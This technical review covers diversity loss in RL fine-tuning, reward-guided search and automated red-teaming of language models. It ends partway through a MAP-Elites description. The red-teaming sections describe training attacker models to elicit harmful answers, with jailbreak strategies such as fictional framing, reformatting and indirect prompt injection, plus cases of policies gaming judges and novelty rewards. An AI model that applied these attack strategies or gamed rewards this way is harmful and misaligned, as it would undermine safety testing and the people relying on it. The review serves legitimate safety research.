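If all eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct, GRPO gives them equal rewards and gets no training signal from the group. If seven of them use the same strategy, DARLING gives those seven a reward of 1/7 each and the eighth a reward of 1, so training makes the rare strategy more common. With two kinds of answer, the rewards balance when each kind's frequency is proportional to its quality score, so scores of 0.91 and 0.90 give an almost even split. DARLING's main advantage over an entropy bonus is that a wrong answer gets no reward, however unusual it is.

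Multiplying quality by diversity requires scores with a meaningful zero. If a reward model gives an answer a negative score, more diversity lowers the reward. Adding standardised quality and diversity scores avoids this, and worked almost as well in Li and colleagues' tests.

The researchers trained Llama models on 10,000 chat requests and counted distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a test of variety. In the 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO lowered the count from 5.28 to 2.08, while DARLING raised it to 5.49. DARLING also won 55.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark scored by a model judge, against 48.7% for GRPO. More than half of that quality gain came from a separate change, which was to stop dividing advantages by the standard deviation. GRPO with the same change won 52.6%, but its count of distinct answers rose only to 2.28, so the diversity reward accounts for most of the added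 variety. In mathematics, DARLING beat GRPO by 2 to 4 points with one attempt and by 8 to 10 points with 128 attempts (pass@128).

A cruder measure of difference is easy to game. When Li and colleagues rewarded answers for four-token sequences that appeared in no other answer, the policy learned to switch languages or comment on how hard the problem was. Its accuracy in mathematics was 22.5%, below GRPO's 23.4%.

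The classifier makes this harder, but a policy can exploit its errors too. The chat version agreed with human labels on 78% of held-out pairs of answers. The mathematics version agreed with another language model's labels 89% of the time. That model was instructed to count two solutions as different even if they shared an approach and differed only in important steps. The chat classifier was trained on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's classifier, so a policy that exploits errors the two share would score well on both.

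In one published example, a user asks for a single shop to buy a leather wallet from and says that no reasoning is needed. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" four times. After training with DARLING, it names Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long justification that the user did not want. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ. The choice of shops is more varied, but some of the measured difference may come from the extra text. Novelty rewards for attackers in automated red-teaming also depend on how difference is measured.

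## Search guided by a reward model

Reward-guided search can reduce the variety of a system's outputs without any training. The simplest version, best-of-n, draws n outputs and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Users who see only the returned outputs are in effect sampling from a narrower policy.

Suppose 20% of a policy's outputs are of kind B, the rest are of kind A, and the reward model scores every B above every A. Best-of-16 returns an A only if all 16 samples are A, which happens with probability 0.8¹⁶, or about 2.8%. It returns a B about 97% of the time, so the effective number of kinds falls from 1.65 to 1.14. The size of the score gap doesn't matter, because best-of-n uses only the ranking.

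If the reward model prefers B even though the A answers are right, best-of-16 selection reduces accuracy from 80% to 3%. The 16 samples almost certainly include a right answer, but the reward model usually ranks a wrong one higher. Drawing more samples makes this worse. Best-of-64 would return an A answer less than once in a million tries. The damage is reversible because selection does not change the policy.

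The KL divergence from the reference policy gives little warning of this. Let u be the share of the reference policy's outputs that score below a given output. For a single sample u is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of n it has density nuⁿ⁻¹. If no two outputs tie, the divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which works out to

ln n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 16 the formula gives about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and at n = 1,000 only 5.9. Earlier papers treated the formula as exact, according to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is an upper bound. If all the A outputs tie with one another and all the B outputs do too, the true divergence in the example is 1.44 nats. So a kind of output that held 80% of the probability can nearly disappear even when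 the divergence is modest. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a much larger bound for the forward divergence, n − 1 − ln n, which is 12.2 nats at n = 16.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how reward errors limit best-of-n in general. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the reference policy's outputs, and let M be the average, over answers from a good comparison policy, of how many times likelier that policy makes them than the reference policy does. With rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the comparison policy's true reward by at most

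M/n + ε√n

Drawing more samples raises the chance of getting a good answer, which shrinks the first term, but it also produces more outputs that the reward model scores too highly. Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems the loss does grow with √n. In their tests on grade-school mathematics with one reward model, accuracy rose at first and then fell as n increased.

### Beam search and shared ancestry

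Step-level beam search selects before the outputs are complete. It relies on a process reward model, which scores the steps of an unfinished solution. (Researchers call models that score solutions, finished or not, verifiers.) The search has two settings, the number of candidates K and the number of paths it keeps, b:

1. The policy writes K candidate first steps.
2. The verifier scores them, and the search keeps the b highest.
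3. The policy writes K/b continuations of each surviving path, which again gives K candidates.
4. Scoring and continuing repeat until the solutions are complete.

With K = 16 and b = 4, if all four continuations of one path outscore the other twelve, every later path has the same first step, and the search cannot return to the alternatives. Paths can come to share a first step even if the scores are random. At each selection, any two of the four survivors then have a one-in-five chance of continuing the same path, so in a ten-step solution, two finished paths have an 87% chance of descending from the same first step. Real scores probably make this happen sooner, since continuations of a highly rated path tend to score highly too.

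If every correct solution starts from a step that the verifier ranks fifth, a search that keeps fewer than five steps loses all of them at once. Small risks also compound over many steps. If a search has a 97% chance of keeping at least one correct path at each of 20 steps, and the risks are independent, it has only a 54% chance of still having one at the end. Hooper, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *ETS* that standard beam search collapses to a few paths, with lower accuracy, even when the beam is wide.

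Even a verifier that makes no errors can cause the same collapse. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, described here for answers of length 20. A policy writes 20 random binary digits. An answer that begins with 1 always receives a reward of 1/512. An answer that begins with 0 receives 1 if its last ten digits are all 0 and nothing otherwise, so its average reward is 1/1024. A verifier that correctly reports the average reward from each point scores paths that begin with 1 higher, so they fill a beam of eight by the fourth digit and the search ends with a reward of 1/512. Sampling each answer in proportion to its probability times its reward would give an average reward of more than 1/3.

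### Where search falls behind repeated sampling

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares beam search with plain repeated sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter models. It tests an outcome verifier, which estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer, and a process verifier, which judges whether each step is correct. The paper measures coverage, which is pass@k with k set to the number of solutions a method finishes.

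On the grade-school benchmark GSM8K, search with the process verifier led repeated sampling by more than 20 points when each method had finished one solution. Search was behind once each had finished 16 solutions, and it trailed by about 5 points at 32. On the harder MATH benchmark, repeated sampling overtook search with the outcome verifier at only 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The table shows search's coverage minus repeated sampling's, in percentage points, for one of the models, DeepSeekMath. Level 5 problems are the hardest, and the last column is for models trained without them.

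| Verifier | Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Outcome | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

The gap is larger than it looks, because search generated eight candidate steps for every path it kept, so repeated sampling did better with roughly an eighth of the text. However, coverage matters most when something, such as a proof checker, can recognise a correct solution. A user who needs a single answer still has to pick one, and coverage doesn't measure how hard that is. Yu and colleagues also suspect that noisy training data weakened their process verifier.

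To find out why searches failed, the researchers completed each partial solution several times and counted it as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches with the outcome verifier, the search had found valid paths at some step but kept none of them.

They then replaced the top-b rule with random selection weighted by exp(score/temperature). At a temperature of 10, scores between 0 and 1 change the weights by at most about 10%, so the selection is almost uniform. It still kept at least one valid path more often than picking the verifier's b highest-scoring paths did, by 1.6 points on GSM8K and 11.2 points on unfamiliar Level 5 problems.

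In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) obtained better results with a process verifier. When they widened the beam from 1 to 4 paths, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 51.2% for a Mistral model and from 71.7% to 75.1% for a Qwen model. When they instead scored paths by the model's own confidence, Qwen's accuracy stayed flat and Mistral's fell by 3.9 points.

Their explanation concerns the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose one correct candidate competes with n − 1 wrong ones, its true quality is higher by Δ, and the scores contain noise of standard deviation σ. The best wrong score is inflated by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), which exceeds Δ once n passes

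1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

A quality gap of 1σ supports fewer than 3 candidates, a gap of 2.33σ supports about 16, and a gap of 3σ supports about 91. Dalal and colleagues used at most 16 candidates per step and measured the accuracy of a single answer, so their gains don't conflict with the losses Yu and colleagues found at larger budgets.

According to *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026), beam search's guarantees depend on a related condition, that the beginnings of the correct solution outrank the alternatives. Where this fails, best-of-n or majority voting may do better because they select only among complete answers. But repeated sampling depends on variety in the policy's outputs, and *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026) points out that extra samples from a narrow policy are redundant.

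### Separate subtrees

Diverse verifier tree search divides the budget among several subtrees and runs an independent beam search in each. With eight subtrees, it produces solutions from eight separately sampled beginnings, regardless of the verifier's scores, but it cannot move budget from an unpromising subtree to a promising one.

Splitting the search into subtrees protects correct paths best when the verifier's errors are independent across subtrees. If each of eight subtrees independently has a 50% chance of losing all its correct paths, the chance that all eight lose them is 0.4%. But the same verifier scores all eight, so if it underrates a particular correct method, it will tend to remove that method from every subtree.

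Separate paths also take more memory, because a server can store the computations for a beginning that paths share only once. Hooper and colleagues measured this effect in REBASE, which gives each path a number of continuations based on its score. REBASE was more accurate than beam search but slower, although both did a similar amount of arithmetic. Their method, ETS, removes paths that are similar in meaning to others. It used 1.8 times less memory for stored computations than REBASE and processed 1.4 times as much text per second, with little loss of accuracy.

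### Particle methods

Particle filtering treats each partial solution as a particle. At every step the policy extends all N particles, the verifier's scores become weights w that sum to 1, and the algorithm draws N particles with replacement according to those weights. Highly rated particles tend to leave several copies, but a low-rated one still has some chance of surviving. The usual measure of variety is the effective sample size,

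ESS = 1 / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size of eight particles with equal weights is 8. If one particle has a weight of 0.65 and the other seven have 0.05 each, it falls to 2.3. If resampling then draws eight particles independently, each of those seven has a 34% chance of being drawn at least once.

In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that process verifiers are overconfident about early steps, so the search commits too soon. To counter this, they raise the selection temperature during the first half of the search whenever the ESS is at most half of N. At the start of the search, the temperature in the example would be 8/2.3, or about 3.5, which flattens the weights and raises the ESS to 7.3.

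On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, the method raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 19.8% to 25.1%, but on AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 21.6% to 21.0%. Giannone and colleagues say the method helps most with few particles, but their scores for two Qwen2.5 models on both tests suggest the opposite, since the gain is larger when the average gives more weight to large particle budgets. They acknowledge that the method can offset overconfidence but not a verifier that is consistently wrong.

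The ESS can also miss a loss of diversity. If all eight particles are copies of one path, their next scores will be similar and the ESS will return to nearly 8, although seven of the original paths are gone. Counting distinct ancestors would reveal the loss. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes "absorbing configurations", in which the particles freeze and lose their diversity, and adds a check to the resampling step to prevent them.

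### Softer selection among complete outputs

Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and picks one at random with weights exp(R/T), where R is the reward and T is a temperature. As T approaches 0, it becomes best-of-n, and at very high T it returns an ordinary sample. As n grows, its distribution approaches the one that maximizes reward with a KL penalty of strength T, and this requires no training.

Unlike best-of-n, soft best-of-n accounts for the size of a reward gap. In the example of A and B, with n = 16 and T = 0.1, it returns a B about 22% of the time if B's lead is 0.01, but 94% of the time if the lead is 0.5. It therefore preserves variety when reward errors are small relative to T. However, its average score is lower, and a low T requires many samples. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the KL divergence from the target by sinh²(1/2T)/n. With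 16 samples, the bound is 0.09 at T = 0.5 but over 300 at T = 0.1, which is too loose to provide any guarantee.

Huang and colleagues propose inference-time pessimism, which replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared one, half the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² under the reference policy. The target becomes

π(y) = π₀(y) × max(0, (R(y) − c)/β)

where c makes the probabilities sum to 1. The algorithm estimates c from one batch of samples, then goes through a second batch and accepts each output with a probability proportional to the last factor. It needs on the order of 1/β samples, and its guarantee does not weaken as the number increases.

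Probability now rises linearly with reward instead of exponentially, so no output can become more than 1 + 1/β times as likely as before (for rewards up to 1). At β = 0.1, the limit is a factor of 11, compared with about 22,000 for the KL-penalised optimum. A bizarre output therefore stays rare even if the verifier badly overrates it. The method assumes that the verifier is accurate on average over the reference policy's outputs, and the best β depends on quantities that developers usually don't know.

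It protects common kinds of answer less well. B started at 20%, so its probability only has to grow fivefold to reach 100%. If B scores 1 and A scores 0, B gets 52% of the probability at β = 0.5 and all of it at β = 0.2, which leaves A with exactly zero.

### Backtracking

Small errors in a verifier can compound over a long output. In another example by Rohatgi and colleagues, a policy writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and any string without a c is correct. If the verifier overrates each step that adds an a by 10%, and the search samples steps in proportion to the verifier's values, then after 100 steps a string of only a's is about 100 times as likely as it should be.

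Value-guided backtracking (VGB) lets the search undo steps. From a partial output, it can add a token, with weight equal to that token's probability times the verifier's value for the result, or delete the last token, with weight equal to the verifier's value for the current output. Half the time it stays put, which the proof requires. If the verifier overrates a partial output, the search moves to it more often but also backtracks from it more often, by the same factor. Over a long enough run these errors cancel, and complete outputs appear in proportion to their reference probability times their final score.

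This preserves the variety of the target distribution, but it requires exact scores for complete outputs and intermediate values within a constant factor of the truth. A verifier that gives a valid step a value of zero breaks the guarantee, since the search will never take that step. The time to produce a complete output grows with the cube of its length, or with the square in an improved version.

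On a bracket-completion task, no setting of two standard methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. When a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote test cases for code, VGB matched the target's spread of lengths better than step-by-step sampling did, but the share of distinct test cases was nearly the same (37.4% against 37.0%).

### A comparison on the same tasks

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these approaches, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter process verifier trained on mathematics. The paper's own method, VGSC, builds five solutions independently. It accepts each proposed step with a probability based on the step's correctness and the chance of eventual success, then takes a majority vote on the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the average covers five benchmarks.

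| Method | MATH | Science questions | Average | Tokens per MATH problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sample | 70.6 | 56.0 | 47.9 | 587 |
| Majority vote, 25 samples | 76.5 | 63.4 | 56.2 | 14,778 |
| Verifier-weighted vote, 25 samples | 80.5 | 67.0 | 59.4 | 14,791 |
| Beam search, step correctness | 77.4 | 44.8 | 46.0 | 19,837 |
| Beam search, chance of success | 80.1 | 64.8 | 58.7 | 12,337 |
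| Particle method | 78.7 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 15,045 |
| VGSC | 81.1 | 70.3 | 63.1 | 15,179 |

On science questions, which were outside the verifier's training domain, beam search guided by step correctness did worse than a single sample, partly because a step that only restates the question is correct but makes no progress. When beam search was guided by the chance of success instead, it beat a single sample by 8.8 points.

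The selection rule also matters. Beam search averaged 60.8%, 2.3 points below VGSC, even when Fadeeva and colleagues gave it both signals and a majority vote over its finished paths. In a smaller test with 100 problems per benchmark, beam search by step correctness began to lose accuracy on science questions when the budget reached about three paths with three candidates each. The sampling methods' accuracy was steadier as the budget grew.

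## Automated red-teaming

In automated red-teaming, an attacker that keeps finding the same weakness leaves the others in place. The usual training loop has four steps:

1. The attacker, a language model, receives a goal, such as eliciting a particular kind of harmful answer, and writes a prompt.
2. The target, which is the model under test, answers the prompt.
3. A judge, usually a classifier or another language model, decides whether the attack succeeded.
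4. The verdict becomes the attacker's reward, and reinforcement learning updates the attacker.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) introduced this approach in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, using a toxicity classifier as the judge. The attacker maximises expected reward, with a KL penalty that keeps its prompts close to natural language. It earns the same reward each time it repeats a successful attack.

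Early in training, a lucky success can have a large effect. If one of 16 attacks in a GRPO group succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9, while each failure gets about −0.26. If half succeed, the advantages are only +1 and −1. Attackers often succeed only a few per cent of the time at first, so early updates strongly reinforce the few attacks that happened to work. The attacker then samples similar attacks more often, and training on those samples narrows its range further.

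### Rewarding novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added an entropy bonus and a reward for novelty to this objective:

J = E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) + α H(π) + Σ λᵢ E[Bᵢ(x)]

Here x is the attack, y is the target's answer, and each Bᵢ measures how different x is from the attacks written so far in training. One measure compares n-grams and the other compares embeddings. An attack becomes less novel each time the attacker repeats it, so this reward, unlike an entropy bonus, depends on the attacker's history.

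The simpler remedies did worse than the novelty rewards in tests. A stronger KL penalty made the attacks more varied but less successful, because the reference policy was not good at red-teaming. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 added less variety than the novelty rewards. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety in embeddings and had no effect on variety in n-grams.

The attacker had only 137 million parameters, but it found 196 prompts that drew answers rated as toxic from Llama 2 Chat, which had scored 0% on a standard toxicity test. In the published examples, however, the prompts are harmless questions, and the answers are confused refusals that a classifier rated 51% to 94% likely to be toxic. Some of these ratings look like mistakes, and an attacker earns the same reward for causing a classifier error as for finding a real weakness.

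### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward, which is also the aim of inverse probability scaling. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, trained attackers this way with the reward

R(x) = exp( average ln p(toxic) / β ) × π₀(x)^(1/γ)

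The first factor measures how toxic the target's answers are, and the second measures how natural the attack sounds. Training minimises

( ln Z + ln π(x) − ln R(x) )²

where Z is a learned constant. The loss is zero for every attack only when π(x) = R(x)/Z, so two attacks with equal rewards must end up equally likely, however common each was at the start. Training also revisits stored attacks, including ones the attacker no longer writes.

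When γ = 1, the target distribution is the KL-regularised optimum with ln p(toxic) as the reward. The method therefore changes how training approaches the target more than the target itself, which can still be very concentrated. Lee and colleagues give three example prompts that all score as almost certain to draw a toxic answer, but the logarithms of their second factors are −26, −83 and −88. Sampling in proportion to reward would make the first prompt about e⁵⁷ times as likely as the second.

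They found it hard to choose β and γ well, so they added a second stage, which retrains the original model with equal weight on every first-stage attack that passes a threshold on both factors. This takes less than 5% of the training time. They report that the resulting attacks were more varied and effective than those of other methods, including attackers with novelty rewards, and that many also worked on models the attacker had not trained against. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) combines the approach with supervised training on examples of attacks.

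### Choosing goals first

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) separates choosing what to elicit from choosing how to elicit it. A language model first produces thousands of goals, each with its own yes-or-no test of success. The attacker then makes several attempts at the same goal. It sees its earlier attempts and gets a higher reward for an attempt that differs from all of them. To avoid rewarding differences in topic, one version removes from each attempt's embedding the directions in which the goals vary. What remains should mostly reflect style and tactics.

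The table shows results against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over three training runs per method. Both diversity columns use distances between embeddings, and the second leaves out the goal directions.

| Method | Diversity | Style diversity | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting without training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Success-only reward | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity-driven | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
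| Generated goals, one attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Generated goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Several attempts, rewarded for style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The success-only attacker wrote nearly the same attack every time. The curiosity-driven attacker did only somewhat better, and its success rate varied greatly between runs. These results may differ from Hong and colleagues' partly because they counted all the attacks written during training, whereas Beutel and colleagues sampled from the finished attacker. An attacker that moves from one narrow pattern to another during training can produce varied attacks overall and still be repetitive at any given moment. Developers who only need a set of test prompts could keep the attacks from training and ignore the final attacker.

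Generating varied goals did not ensure that the attacker pursued them. The success reward averaged two scores, one from a general moderation classifier and one from the goal's own test, so the attacker could get half the reward while ignoring the goal. Only 15% of the one-attempt attacks and 3% of those with several attempts succeeded by their goals' own tests.

The problem did not arise with indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the target reads, such as web pages. For these, the goal's own test was the only measure of success. The attacker trained on several attempts met its goal 42% of the time, while the version rewarded for style met it 35% of the time but used more varied tactics.

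### Entropy control changes the phrasing

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, tested whether entropy control could keep a GRPO attacker's attacks varied. They trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-4.1 for 200 steps. The first had no entropy control. The second had an adaptive entropy bonus on the first five tokens, which usually determine the attack's strategy. The third used OPEFO, which balances updates that raise entropy against updates that lower it.

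| Entropy control | Token entropy | Embedding distance | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.02 | 0.30 | 83.9% |
| Entropy bonus | 1.60 | 0.34 | 73.4% |
| OPEFO | 1.17 | 0.30 | 83.8% |

Without the bonus, almost every attack presented the request as part of a work of fiction. The bonus brought in other settings, such as professional training, but the attacks still placed the request inside an invented, innocent-looking scenario. Raising the bonus's maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15 made the output incoherent. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the attacks lack variety in strategy, which token entropy does not measure.

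### How much variety an attacker loses

Two studies from November 2026 tracked the loss of diversity update by update. The first, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker in three separate runs against Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The attacker was rewarded only for success, as judged by a classifier. After every two attacker updates, the target was trained with DPO to refuse attacks that had worked. Each run had 24 attacker updates and 12 target updates.

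After each attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviours that were not in its training set. Tava measured attack diversity retention, which compares the attacks on the same behaviour before and after training:

retention = Σ d(trained) / Σ d(untrained)

Here d is the average embedding distance between attacks on one behaviour, and the sums run over behaviours. A value of 1 means no loss.

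Retention ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs, though in two of them it first rose, to 1.41 and 1.66. Meanwhile, the share of behaviours on which the first attack succeeded against the untrained target rose from at most 4% to 85%, 58% and 77%.

The mix of strategies changed too. Hypothetical framing, in which the attacker presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment, grew from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Requests to put the content into another format, such as a summary or translation, fell from 53% to 16%. At the end, however, hypothetical framing made up 79% of successes in one run and only 32% in another.

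Attacks also grew longer, roughly doubling in length in two runs, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing attacks of similar length raised the final figures to between 0.68 and 0.72. The uncertainty intervals then stayed below 1 but extended above 0.75, the threshold Tava had set in advance for a clear reduction. Training was also stopped after the unadjusted intervals had dropped below 0.75 in all three runs, which may make the result look stronger than it is.

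### Where the narrowing comes from

A follow-up study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause of the reduction in diversity. In each of 24 iterations, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 behaviours. One run retrained the target as before, one kept it frozen, and one retrained it but halved the attacker's learning rate. The table shows retention and the share of test attacks that worked on the untrained target.

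| Run | Retention, iteration 12 | Retention, iteration 24 | Success, iteration 12 | Success, iteration 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target retrained | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Target frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Retrained, half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

The large gap at iteration 12 had almost closed by iteration 24. By then, more than 80% of the training attacks in the first two runs began with the same four words, even though they targeted 96 different behaviours.

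Tava considered six possible causes:

- **The target adapts.** If the attacks narrowed because the target had learned to refuse all the others, freezing the target should have prevented it. Diversity fell anyway, and sooner. Retraining delayed the loss by about six iterations, but the loss did not depend on it.
- **Some attacks simply work better.** An attack that most resembled a successful one from the previous iteration succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than other attacks on the same behaviour. This was true in all three runs and did not weaken after the target was updated. The advantage is real, but its source is unknown. It could be a weakness in the target, a preference of the judge or something in the attacks themselves.
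- **The reward reinforces success.** Successful attacks were more alike than valid attacks in general after every one of the 72 updates in the first study. Tava judges this consistent with all the records but untested as a cause.
- **The cap on training data distorts the sample.** Each update used at most 512 attacks, chosen at random. They had the same diversity as the full set and nearly the same mix of strategies, so Tava rules this out.
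- **A few huge updates do the damage.** The run with the halved learning rate had only small updates and still lost 30% of its diversity. Tava rules out update size as the main cause, though large early updates may have given the frozen run a head start.
- **The measure is misleading.** Adjusting for length raised retention at iteration 24 by 0.05 to 0.14, so length explains part of the fall but not all of it.

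The second and third causes are hard to separate. If success depends on any feature of an attack, successful attacks will share that feature and so be more alike, even if the attacker never learns from them. Their similarity therefore shows which attacks the reward favors, but not how much training shifted the attacker toward them. Tava did not measure how each update changed the probability of particular attacks, or vary the reward. Some reinforcement is almost certain, because policy-gradient training is designed to make rewarded outputs more likely, but it is unclear how much of the narrowing this explains.

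Reweighting attacks by their success rate could explain much of the rise of the most common opening, according to a rough calculation. Between iterations 7 and 12 of the run with the retrained target, attacks with that opening succeeded 35% of the time and the others 21%. If each update only reweighted attacks in proportion to those rates, an opening used in 10% of attacks would reach 87% after eight updates. In the run, the most common opening made up 7–16% of attacks around iterations 7 to 11 and at least 83% from iteration 21.

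The delay from retraining the target is less certain. Each condition was run only once, with the same random seed, and the frozen and retrained runs already differed by 0.16 in retention at iteration 2, before their settings diverged. The first study's three runs also retrained the target, and their retention at iteration 12 was 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70, so the retrained run's 0.891 was unusually high. Using the average of all four runs reduces the gap to the frozen run from 0.40 to 0.27. Halving the learning rate also slowed the attacker's progress, and at equal success rates that run was less varied than the one with the full rate. Both studies used a single judge and a single embedding model, and no human checked the verdicts.

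### A diversity term in a general-purpose attacker

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) set out to build an attacker that could pursue any goal described in plain language, including goals missing from its training. They used a larger model to generate specific examples of each goal, ways to disguise a request, and a scoring guide for the judge. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts that combined these.

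The version that scored best on the training goals succeeded on them 85% of the time, up from 34% before training. On new goals, which the researchers scored with separate detection programs, success rose from 21% to 29%. Successful attacks became slightly less varied on average.

The researchers then added a reward for attacks that differed from a fixed set written by the untrained model. In one configuration, this increased diversity and success on new goals but slightly reduced success on the training goals. In the configuration that had worked best without this reward, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on the training goals. The cause is unclear because the two configurations differed in the target, the judge and the length of training, and the researchers had enough compute for only one run of each. They weighted the diversity reward equally with the original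 reward, and a smaller weight might have prevented the collapse.

The term's design also lets an attacker satisfy it by repeating a single attack unlike anything in the fixed set. This did not happen in the successful run, but the researchers read the attacks and could not identify anything new that the term had added.

### Meeting a novelty reward by rewording

An attacker can satisfy most novelty rewards without finding a new weakness, and rewards based on n-grams are the easiest to satisfy. In Tava's second study, attacks on the same behaviour shared so few three-word sequences that their average distance was already 0.95 out of 1 at the first iteration. That distance hardly changed while the attacks converged on one opening and their embeddings moved closer together. A reward based on it would have given the attacker almost no incentive to vary its attacks further.

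An attack's embedding depends on more than its strategy. Beutel and colleagues noticed that attackers could increase their measured diversity by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised length. They also found that the curiosity-driven attacks looked much the same to a human reader despite their higher diversity scores. Removing the goal directions from the embeddings prevents the attacker from being rewarded for changing the topic, but it may still be rewarded for changing the tone or setting.

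Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies directly, or giving the attacker several instructions during training. Rainbow Teaming, a search method, sorts attacks into preset categories. But categories can also hide narrowing within them. In one of Tava's runs, the attacks became more evenly spread across attack families, while the average distance between attacks within a family fell from 0.208 to 0.130. A reward for using all the families equally would have increased.

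### What a narrow attacker teaches a defender

When developers train the target on the attacks that succeed against it, the training data is dominated by the kinds of attack that the attacker produces most often. In Tava's run with the retrained target, hypothetical framing grew over six rounds from 16% to 56% of the attacks used to train the target. The rarest kinds of attack can drop out of the training data. Obfuscation, which disguises the request with encodings or misspellings, made up 0.1% of successes in the last three updates of the first study. At that rate, with at most 64 attacks per round used to train the target, it would appear about once in 16 rounds, and the runs lasted 12 rounds.

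Repeatedly training the target on one kind of attack did not make it immune to that attack either. From round 8, the target preferred the intended answer more strongly than the original model did on all of the last 20 training pairs in each update. Yet 57% to 65% of the attacker's training attacks succeeded in the final iterations. Each target update was only about 12 optimiser steps, so more training might have worked better.

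Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a target model against their 14-billion-parameter attacker. This reduced attack success from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) found in the wild. AdvGame, a method that trains both the attacker and the target on preferences, reached 4.7% on HarmBench and 10.3% on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that their attacker's narrow range may explain the weakness on DAN, but the two methods differ in other ways, so the comparison does not establish the cause. They stopped training the target once the attacker's reward levelled off because they expected further training to overfit the target to that narrow range.

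Lee and colleagues came closer to directly testing whether varied attacks make target models more robust. They trained target models to refuse attacks generated by different methods and found that the model trained on GFlowNet attacks was more robust than those trained on attacks from other reinforcement learning methods. But the attack sets differed in effectiveness as well as variety. To isolate variety, researchers would need to train two identical models on equally many, equally successful attacks, using one family of attacks for the first model and several for the second. They would then test both models on families absent from both training sets.

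## Populations and quality-diversity search

Most trained attackers in red-teaming are single policies, each trained to raise one score. Quality-diversity search instead stores many solutions, and a new one can replace only a stored solution of the same kind. For example, a strong role-play attack cannot displace a weaker attack that uses slang.

### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the algorithm that most of this work builds on. The user chooses a score to maximise and a few descriptors, which are features by which the solutions should differ. In one of their examples, the search looks for the fastest robot at every combination of height and weight. It works as follows:

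1. Divide each descriptor into ranges or categories. Each combination of them is one cell in a grid.
2. Generate some random solutions and place each in the cell that matches its descriptors. If several land in one cell, keep the best.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and mutate a copy of its solution, meaning change it in some random way.
4. Measure the copy's descriptors and its score.
5. Store the copy if its cell is empty or if it beats the cell's current holder. Otherwise discard it.
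6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out.

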